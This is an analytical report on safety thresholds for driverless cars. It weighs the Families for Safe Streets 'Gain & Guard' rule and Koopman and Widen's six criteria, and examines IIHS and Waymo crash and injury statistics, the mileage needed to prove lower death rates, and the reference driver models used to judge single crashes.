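The campaign group Families for Safe Streets (2026) released a much stricter proposal on 24 June 2026. People who had lost loved ones in traffic crashes, or seen them seriously injured, founded the group in 2014. Its 75-page framework, *Safety First, Always*, contains a "Gain & Guard Rule" with two conditions for full-scale commercial deployment:

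- **Gain:** the driving system must show at least a tenfold reduction in the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes compared with human driving. This is an average over all the environments where the system has permission to operate, weighted by how much it drives in each.
- **Guard:** the system must not increase those rates in any single one of these environments.

An environment here is a set of operating limits, such as highways in daylight or city streets in rain. Under the Guard condition, a company can't use an excellent record on easy roads to offset a dangerous one elsewhere.

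Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, says in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that the tenfold floor should eventually rise towards 100 times safer. His model is commercial aviation, which he puts at up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger mile. He credits its record to regulation, including independent certification before an aircraft carries passengers and independent investigation of crashes. But airliners also have professional crews, controlled airspace and no pedestrians, so their record can't show how much of the safety gap better regulation would close on city streets.

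Large safety multiples also prevent fewer additional deaths than they seem to. Out of every 100 deaths, a system twice as safe as people prevents 50, one four times as safe prevents 75, one ten times as safe prevents 90, and one 100 times as safe prevents 99. Suppose a fleet four times as safe as people is ready to replace driving that kills 100 people a year. If its release is delayed for a year, until it is ten times as safe, 75 people die whom it would have saved. The improved fleet then saves 15 more lives a year than the original would have, so it takes five years to make up for those deaths. If the cars would have improved just as quickly in service, the delay never makes up for them.

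In response, the group proposes that regulators move a system through five stages, from simulation to full deployment. Supervised pilot fleets could operate before reaching the tenfold level, and Miller reports example thresholds of two and four times safer for them. These pilots would reduce the harm from delay but not eliminate it, because they replace only a little human driving. A firm threshold might also make companies improve faster, but the RAND model would include this effect only if its user assumed it.

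Miller, who discloses that he contributed to the framework, argues that the tenfold floor is realistic because Waymo has already reached it. The company's figures only partly support this. It reports 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which is better than tenfold. But its 82 percent reduction in injury-causing crashes is a factor of about 5.6, and the rule requires tenfold for injuries as well. To show a tenfold reduction in deaths from the 2025 American average with 95 percent confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 2.7 billion miles without a single death. Even the ratio for ordinary crashes depends on comparable counts, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) points out that these are hard to get because crash-reporting rules and practices differ. Read literally, the rule would probably keep Waymo, the industry leader, in the pilot stages.

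The Guard condition is harder still to apply. Suppose that over the miles a fleet drives, people would have had 100 injury crashes, 96 in the city and 4 on unlit rural roads. The fleet has 4 in the city and 6 on the rural roads. Its total of 10 just satisfies Gain, but it fails Guard because it did worse than people on the rural roads. If those roads had accounted for 20 of the 100 human crashes, any fleet that did worse than people there would have had more than 20 crashes and failed Gain anyway. So Guard adds to Gain only in environments with less than a tenth of the human crashes, where data is scarcest. In this example, a system as safe as people on rural roads would have six or more crashes there about one time in five by chance.

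Miller raises the same problem more generally, warning that one unlucky crash in a small environment could disqualify a good system everywhere, or that regulators could dismiss a real danger as noise. He proposes that states agree on a common list of environments and a minimum amount of data for each. Regulators would then count injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations in each environment instead of relying on deaths. This would make the condition workable, although a system with few minor crashes could still have a rare and deadly fault.

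### Six criteria instead of one average

Koopman and Widen think that regulators and companies pay too much attention to the total number of deaths. They argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must satisfy six criteria at the same time:

1. a positive risk balance under comparable conditions
2. no transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups
3. no negligent driving by the computer
4. conformity with the industry's own safety standards
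5. compliance with regulators' requirements about specific risks
6. attention to ethics and fairness.

Even the risk balance is difficult to calculate, because the drivers used for comparison differ from the automated cars in many ways. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. If a company compared its cars on safe roads with a statewide average, the cars could therefore appear several times safer than human drivers without driving any better. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly argues against using a national death rate, and adds that a risk target should account for whether vulnerable road users bear more of the danger.

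The cars differ too. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths than the average of all cars, where the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same vehicles would be even safer with a person at the wheel. They call this a "risk subsidy", because the braking system prevents enough deaths to hide the harm that the automation does. The fairest comparison for a new automated car is a new ordinary one, which is a higher standard to meet.

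The negligence criterion concerns how a crash happens. In law, negligence is failing to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone that way could not excuse it by pointing to twenty years without a crash, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to excuse a computer. The example also shows why total deaths can be a poor guide to what engineers should do next. If a software change would remove the one cause of all the remaining deaths at reasonable cost, failing to make it is hard to defend, however low the total is.

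The standards and the specific regulatory requirements matter most before a fleet has driven far enough to produce a meaningful death rate. Until then, regulators have to rely on evidence about how a company designed and tested its system.

If each of the six criteria is a veto, a system could be rejected for failing just one, and people it would have saved would die in crashes with human drivers. Koopman and Widen defend several of their criteria by predicting what the public will accept, but they support those predictions with more invented cases than survey evidence. The ban on negligence and the limit on risk transfer are better justified, because both protect people who could object on their own behalf, whether or not the public agreed.

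### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians among them

An invented example isolates the question of risk transfer. Human drivers in some region cause 100 deaths a year, and an automated fleet that replaced them would cause 50:

| | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 25 | −69% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | −50% |

By RAND's reasoning, regulators should deploy this fleet at once. Koopman and Widen would object that it moves risk onto pedestrians. The philosopher Patrick Lin made a similar objection early on, as *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) recounts. He argued that reducing total deaths may still be unethical if it makes one group safer by making another less safe. A 2020 European Commission report cited by Koopman and Widen would also rule out the fleet, because it recommends that no category of road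 user should face more harm than before. The British draft principles would allow the fleet unless the increased risk to pedestrians counted as "disproportionate".

The fleet fails the Gain condition because it is only twice as safe. It might still pass the Guard condition, which covers places and driving conditions, because total deaths could fall in every one of them while pedestrian deaths rose. Miller notes that the framework separately requires cars to detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device. That would address one cause of unequal risk, but a car that detects a pedestrian perfectly can still pass too close.

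A tenfold improvement in average safety would indirectly protect the pedestrians in this example, because total deaths would fall to 10 and pedestrian deaths could therefore be no higher than 10, down from 20. Smaller groups don't get the same protection. Cyclists account for about 3 percent of American road deaths, so their deaths could double from 3 to 6 even if total deaths fell from 100 to 10.

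Whether the fleet is to blame for the extra pedestrian deaths depends partly on how much people walk. If people walked twice as far because the streets felt safer, 25 deaths would mean a lower risk per mile on foot than 20 did before. If they walked the same amount, each pedestrian is in more danger and gets nothing in return, unless they also travel by car. Many people do both, and someone who rides as much as the average person gains much more than they lose. A child who walks to school, or an adult who can't afford the fare, may be worse off.

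Refusing the fleet would save 5 pedestrians a year, but 55 more occupants would die. Few people would think that fair if these were the only options, but usually there are others. Suppose the engineers could make the cars brake earlier whenever someone might step into the road. The cars would then be hit from behind more often, and the result might be 32 occupant deaths and 20 pedestrian deaths. The total of 52 is two more than without the change, but no group is worse off than it was with human drivers. Someone who cares only about the total must reject the change, but someone who thinks pedestrians have a claim against being put in extra danger can plausibly accept it when the difference is two deaths. The claim would be much harder to defend if the difference were twenty.

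### What the public asks for

Surveys and workshops suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be far safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement. The gap between these figures makes it risky to claim that the public demands a single level of safety.

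The British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) drew on six workshops in urban Leicester, the small city of Stirling and a rural part of Norfolk, with separate sessions for the 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers. Participants completed surveys before and after discussing casualty statistics, questioning an expert and sorting driving scenarios.

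Most workshop participants rejected the average driver as a standard. They accepted the careful and competent driver once they understood that this meant better than average. The share who thought it a reasonable benchmark rose from 38 percent before the workshops to 73 percent afterwards, mainly because fewer people were unsure. Part of the rise probably reflects the explanation they received, since the organisers had shown them a graph that placed this driver at the top of the range. The sample was also not representative of the country.

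Several participants still wanted more. One suggested that the cars should be better than the top 5 percent of drivers, and some rural drivers expected them to make no mistakes, though they admitted this might be impossible in traffic with human drivers. Their reasons were mostly practical: a machine doesn't get stressed, it can see in all directions, and the point of having it is to reduce deaths. An urban non-driver disagreed and argued for giving the cars the same leniency as human drivers, who don't all lose their licences when one of them crashes.

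Participants also distrusted the companies' own claims. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world records of collisions, injuries and deaths. They recognised that they would demand stronger proof before deployment than afterwards, once the cars were familiar.

### Bias or a fair demand?

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, attribute much of the demand for extremely safe self-driving cars to two psychological biases. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine more than a person who performs no better. The other is the better-than-average effect. Most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that matches the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving.

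A car that is only as safe as the average driver would be less safe than many people's own driving, because drunk and reckless drivers make the average much worse than ordinary sober driving. By Koopman's estimate, even a car 10 percent safer than the American average would be about twice as deadly as an unimpaired driver. A sober, attentive person can therefore refuse such a car without overestimating their own skill, but people who are not especially careful overestimate theirs when they refuse it for the same reason.

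Some of the extra caution about machines is also justified. Two human drivers seldom make the same mistake at the same moment, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. Koopman and Widen write that a faulty update, or a power cut that disables traffic signals, could cause many severe crashes at once. A good safety record would give little warning of such an event.

Uncertainty is another reason to ask for a margin. If differences in roads alone can distort a comparison by a factor of five, a fleet that appears ten times safer than human drivers may be only twice as safe, and one that appears twice as safe may be less safe than they are. A wide margin makes sense while the comparisons are this crude, but it should shrink as the evidence improves, so uncertainty can't justify a permanent demand for cars 100 times safer.

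The strongest moral argument for a higher standard concerns consent. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, can't opt out of the risk from driverless cars, and the companies that create that risk profit from the cars. But pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and delivery and taxi firms profit from those. Someone killed by a drunk driver while regulators wait for a better machine also had a risk imposed on them, and a larger one if the existing machine was already safer than human drivers. Consent therefore gives pedestrians a good reason to insist that automation not increase the danger they already face, but much less reason to keep out a car that would halve that danger just because it doesn't yet cut it by 90%.

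## Do driverless cars crash less than people do?

Waymo is the only company that has published enough about its driving for outsiders to calculate how often its cars crash and compare that with human drivers. In the cities where it operates, its cars crash far less often than people do and are in far fewer crashes that hurt someone. It is still uncertain whether they also kill fewer people.

### Counting the same kind of crash

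The most useful independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In a July 2026 preprint, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers have been hard to compare, mainly because companies must report more kinds of crashes than people do. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, and until June 2025 it covered almost any physical contact. One company reported that a car had scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. People generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and often they don't. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes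 go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions one by one. They merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records, which left 977 incidents, and dropped 241 that happened off public roads or with a human driving, were not really crashes, or had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. They always counted crashes that set off an airbag, but usually not those in which somebody complained of pain and then left. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raises the automated cars' crash count. This left 159 crashes, and in 64 of them a Waymo was driving with nobody at the wheel.

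The data on human drivers come from police records for the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49.

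Both rates count crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. According to Waymo's safety page, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make the fleet look about 75 percent worse than it was.

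The Institute's result depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The reviewers thought 308 of these 372 crashes were too minor to report, and they would have to be wrong about 139 of them for the two rates to be equal.

Some of the companies' crash reports mention the police, which allows a rough check on the reviewers' judgments. Reports mentioned the police for 68 percent of the crashes that reviewers judged reportable, 42 percent of the "maybes" and 16 percent of those they dismissed. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes, if anything. The percentages don't clearly support that, since they imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, more than the 159 in the count. If 16 percent of the dismissed Waymo crashes belonged in the count,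 Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44 percent below the human rate.

### Four cities

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
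| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

Austin is the only city where Waymo did worse than average drivers, but only slightly: it had two crashes, and they would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true crash rate there could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

The San Francisco gap is narrower than those in Phoenix and Los Angeles, and chance could nearly explain it. It may also be an underestimate. Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself, while the human figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and dense districts generally have more crashes per mile. The Phoenix gap may be an overestimate, because Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, so its police records probably include more of the minor crashes involving human drivers.

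### Fault, roads and empty cars

Teoh and colleagues counted every crash a Waymo car was in, whoever caused it. They judged that the Waymo car was or might have been the main cause in 10 of the 64 crashes, and it was standing still in 28. Crashes caused by other people still matter because needless braking, a concern of Uber's engineers, can lead to a collision from behind without putting the car legally at fault. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. But the 40 percent figure is based on 13 crashes, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more.

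The study includes too few crashes with people outside vehicles to show whether automation moves risk onto them. There was one crash with a pedestrian, one with a motorcyclist and three with cyclists. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62 percent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

Road type is harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Nobody has the human mileage for each speed limit, so these shares can't be turned into rates. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre Mcity, objected that it was unfair to compare mostly slow urban driving with human driving in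 general. Leaving out freeways partly answers this objection, but the human figures still include fast suburban roads. On the other hand, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of the human ones. If that is because Waymo does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is biased against Waymo.

Empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure, explain some of Waymo's lower injury rate but not most of it. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car had passengers. If the crashes of empty cars had hurt people as often as the others did, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and Waymo's rate on this broader count of injuries would have been 66 percent below the human rate instead of 75 percent.

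The study compares Waymo with the average driver, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating that benchmark doesn't by itself make a car safe. If unimpaired drivers had half the average crash rate, as Koopman's estimate suggests for deaths, they would have about 2.0 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 37 percent lower. Halving the average rate is a demanding test, because the gap between sober and average drivers is probably smaller for minor crashes than for deaths. Nobody can measure the crash rate of unimpaired drivers directly, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

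### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times the distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles in the same four cities and Atlanta to the end of June 2026. The company publishes percentages and differences, which can be used to work out the approximate counts. The last column is calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, a standard way to put a range around a count of rare events.

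| | Crashes with a Waymo | Average drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag inflated | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's researchers build their human benchmark differently from the Institute's. Kristofer Kusano, a Waymo researcher, says in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) that people leave many minor crashes unreported, so the company concentrates on injuries. His team takes police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The weighting can matter a lot. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated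 Driving Systems* that when a robotaxi service in San Francisco opened commercially, it moved into busier areas where the expected human crash rate was over 30 percent above the county's. Kusano's team also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 percent that people don't report.

These choices produce a much higher human rate than the Institute's, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles against 1.49. In San Francisco the human rates are 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo's rate is also higher in its own data, at 0.67 against 0.28, partly because the company counts injuries that the Institute's reviewers would have thought too slight to report. The overall human rate and Waymo's rate are both roughly two and a half times the Institute's figures, so the two studies find nearly the same reduction.

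Comparing Waymo's higher figure for itself with the Institute's lower figure for people still gives Waymo 55 percent fewer injury crashes, even though this sets a nearly complete count for the cars against an incomplete one for human drivers. Removing only the allowance for unreported crashes gives a reduction of about 74 percent. Both reductions fall below the 79–85 percent interval because it accounts for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

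Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag result also suggests that empty cars do not explain the fall in injuries. The result has held up as the fleet has grown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered only 7.14 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that a peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

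The greater mileage makes the figures for people outside vehicles clearer than the Institute's. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where average drivers would have had 93. For cyclists it had 9 against 65, and for motorcyclists 8 against 43. So far, Waymo's record does not show the danger discussed earlier, that a fleet might save its passengers while hurting more pedestrians. The smallest improvement is in rear-end collisions, which fell by 48 percent and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

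A lower crash rate per mile reduces the total number of crashes only if enough of the miles replace human driving. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. At 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's fleet reduces the total as long as more than 18 percent of its miles replace miles that people would have driven. Most robotaxi services would probably exceed that share. Waymo uses the wrong test when it argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel the benefit.

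### Insurance claims

Liability claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, because people generally claim against the party they hold responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo researchers studied claims over 3.8 million miles of Waymo driving in a peer-reviewed paper published in 2024. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims.

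A later study, which Waymo still describes as under peer review, covers 25 million miles. It found 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which allows for the newer safety equipment that worried Koopman and Widen. Newer cars had roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer claims, but that explains little of Waymo's advantage.

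The claims come from a different source than the police and federal reports, so the same reporting errors are unlikely to affect both. However, the papers are less independent than the Institute's study because Waymo employees helped write them.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not how far their cars drive, and Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only one company had released enough data for a rigorous analysis. A crash count means very little without the mileage. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had 18 crashes in California so far in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). That would be 18 crashes per million miles if its cars drove one million miles, but 1.8 if they drove ten million.

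Tesla's robotaxis have the same problem. A spokesman for the Institute told Zipper that the data on Tesla's and Zoox's services were insufficient to draw any conclusion. A mileage total from Tesla would help but wouldn't be enough for a fair comparison. Tesla's Austin service recently moved its closing time from 10 to 11 p.m., so the human benchmark would have to leave out the hours after midnight, when people crash more often.

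The American order applies only on American roads, so it provides no crash data on the fleets that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run in Chinese cities. Waymo's record can't be used as a substitute. To compare the Chinese fleets with human drivers, researchers would need driverless mileage by city, a crash definition that matches Chinese police records, and a human crash rate for the same streets.

Raw totals are misleading even for Waymo. Its reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, mainly because it had many more cars there. The Los Angeles Times also reports that its crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may be real, but in June 2025 the federal reporting order stopped covering many trivial contacts (Waymo, 2025). Totals from before and after that change are therefore not directly comparable.

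The system also relies on companies to report honestly. Some sceptics think companies have an incentive to omit or misclassify crashes. In 2024, NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise after the company failed to fully report a crash in which its car had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo replies that NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting legally obliges it to report, and that NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies. Outsiders can check Waymo's published crash list against the federal database, but they depend on the company for mileage figures.

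Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. They also ask for one record per crash, the injury scale that police use, and limits on redaction, because some companies had blacked out entire descriptions. They want the federal data to distinguish remote staff who steer a car from those who only advise it, which the data don't do now. A low crash rate reflects the remote helpers as well as the cars. Missy Cummings, an engineering researcher at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim should include how much remote help the cars receive.

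### Why deaths take so many miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report of 2016, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Suppose it drives *n* miles without a death. If its true rate were *r* deaths per mile, the probability of such a clean record would be about

*e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>.

Once this falls to 5 percent, or one in twenty, the fleet has shown with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below *r*. Solving for the distance gives

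*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below the human rate, which it puts at 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer, and at the American rate for the first half of 2026 it would be 294 million miles.

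This is the easiest case because it assumes no deaths. With two deaths, the same test requires about 578 million miles. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates from RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters little for these figures, because the 8.8 billion miles would include 96 deaths, enough for the normal distribution to work well, and the formula for zero deaths doesn't use it.

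Ordinary crashes provide evidence much sooner than fatal ones. For the Institute's 64 crashes in 50 million miles, the exact Poisson method gives a 95 percent interval of 49 to 82 crashes, or 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The human rate of 4.06 is far above that range. But 50 million miles is too short a distance to show much about deaths. Human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have had none about one time in three.

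Waymo's cars have since driven many more miles, and some have been in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times describes three: one in San Francisco involving at least six vehicles, one in Arizona in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, and one in Dallas that killed a pedestrian in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

In January 2026, when there had been two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had a higher death rate per mile than average American drivers. By the end of June the mileage had more than doubled, apparently without another death, and the same calculation put Waymo below the average. With so few deaths, the rate is too unstable to support either conclusion.

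Raifman's comparison is also harsher on Waymo than on human drivers. The national rate counts the San Francisco death once and divides by the miles of all vehicles on the road, but his calculation assigns the whole death to the Waymo, which was only one of the vehicles in the crash. A fairer comparison, which the Institute's data allow, counts vehicles in fatal crashes on both sides. The human rate in the Institute's four cities was 2.2 per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's total of two is encouraging, but a fleet no safer than average would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96 percent below the human rate to about 20 percent above it.

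Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, accepts that the company hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results and the steep fall in serious injuries make a lower death rate plausible. But simulations, like other tests, cover only foreseen situations, and a fleet's serious crashes could be few but unusually deadly.

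### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the fleet has a single crash rate. Waymo's totals cover many software versions going back to 2020, and Liu doubts that it makes sense to combine the records of versions 1.0 to 3.0. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad release could make a car dangerous overnight. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Cummings suggested that a flawed update might have been the cause. Waymo did not address that suggestion directly.

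The same problem weakens a popular medical analogy. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's results to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working so well. But the treated patients in such a trial all receive the same drug, whereas Waymo's software changed between 2021 and 2026.

Waymo replies that splitting the record by release would leave too few miles in each part. It also says that recent driving makes up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast, and that it tests every release before use. Resetting the count to zero with each release would discard too much, since a release may change only a small part of the system. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who co-wrote a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's work, argues for a middle position, in which past miles count in full only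 if nothing relevant has changed. In this view, what those miles add depends on how much confidence the design and testing had already justified.

The number of miles needed to show that a software update is safe depends on the outcome being measured. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a new release would need only about 800,000 miles without an injury to show that it was safer than average drivers. Two injury crashes in 3 million miles would also be enough. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so a release that injured people at the human rate should become apparent within weeks. Serious injuries would require about 14 million miles without one, and deaths would require hundreds of millions, by which time Waymo would almost certainly have replaced the release.

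## How is a single driving decision judged against a careful human's?

Engineers judge a single crash using a reference driver model, a computer simulation of how a careful human would respond, because fleet crash rates can't be used to judge individual crashes. They reconstruct the seconds before the crash, replace the driving system with the simulated human, and see whether the simulated human also crashes, and at what speed. The result depends on the simulated human's reaction time and on how long before the crash the simulation starts.

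### The simple model in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane on a motorway. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two driver models to separate preventable situations, where the system should avoid a crash, from unpreventable ones. The models apply to three kinds of conflict: a car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes.

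Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, set out how the first model responds when a car cuts in from the next lane:

1. The other car may drift up to 0.375 metres either side of the middle of its lane without causing any response.
2. Once it drifts farther, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver can brake.
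4. The driver then brakes only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding.
5. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared and stays there. The driver never steers.

Suppose the simulated driver is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) and a car doing 15 metres per second starts to move into its lane. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the two delays, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by a further 3.9 metres before the speeds match. If the gap starts at 21 metres or more, the simulated driver avoids the other car, and the driving system should too. If it starts at 15 metres, the simulated driver hits the other car and the crash counts as unpreventable.

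Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes, recorded in the cars of American volunteers, in which another car had cut in. They removed the human's braking from each reconstruction and let the model respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the humans had, and it crashed in three cases where they had avoided a collision. Choosing near-crashes favours the humans, because by definition they avoided crashing, but the bias is slight because only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes.

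The second model uses fuzzy logic to grade how serious a threat is, instead of testing it against a fixed threshold, and brakes in proportion. It generally braked much earlier than the humans, perhaps because it overreacted to small sideways movements. If a benchmark brakes too late, a driving system is excused for crashes that alert people avoid, while if it brakes too early, a crash may count as preventable when hardly anyone could have prevented it. Since the regulation offers both models as guidance, the same crash could be excusable under one and not under the other.

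### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Reaction time is harder to measure in real traffic than in a laboratory, because there is seldom a clear moment to start timing from, such as a light coming on. A car waiting in a side road, for example, may creep forward for a second or two before it is obvious that the driver is pulling out.

Waymo's earlier model, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), deals with this by measuring response time from the moment events first depart from what the driver expected. In the method described in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), surprising evidence then builds up until the driver responds. According to slides by Victor, the company fitted the model to the response times of unimpaired people who were watching the road.

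NIEON is a demanding benchmark because nobody watches the road all the time. Waymo tested NIEON in its simulations of the fatal crashes in Chandler. According to The Robot Report, NIEON prevented 62 percent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent, while Waymo's software prevented 75 percent and reduced the risk by 93 percent. If these simulations are sound, attention alone would have prevented most of the crashes. But NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, so it is little help in judging whether the person should have been driving more slowly beforehand.

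### The Reference Driver

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a more ambitious model, the Reference Driver (ReD). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo and three for Delft University of Technology.

Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people constantly predict what they are about to perceive and act to keep surprise low. In this theory, "surprise" covers unwanted outcomes as well as unexpected ones. For example, a driver expects and strongly prefers to pass an oncoming car safely. If that car swerves into the driver's lane, the driver's predictions suddenly include a collision, and the driver looks for a plan with a better expected outcome. The model scores each plan by its "expected free energy", which is lower when the plan leads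 to preferred outcomes or provides useful information.

ReD repeats the same cycle many times during a conflict. It estimates the other car's distance and speed from how large the car looks and how quickly it seems to grow, as a person does, so it can miss a small change in a distant car's speed. It then predicts many paths the other car might take, giving more weight to those that obey the rules of the road unless the other driver has already broken them. If the current plan looks bad, surprise accumulates, and when it reaches a threshold, ReD compares a limited number of new plans. It favours plans that keep its speed, stay in its lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safe distance, and above all avoid a collision or make it less severe.

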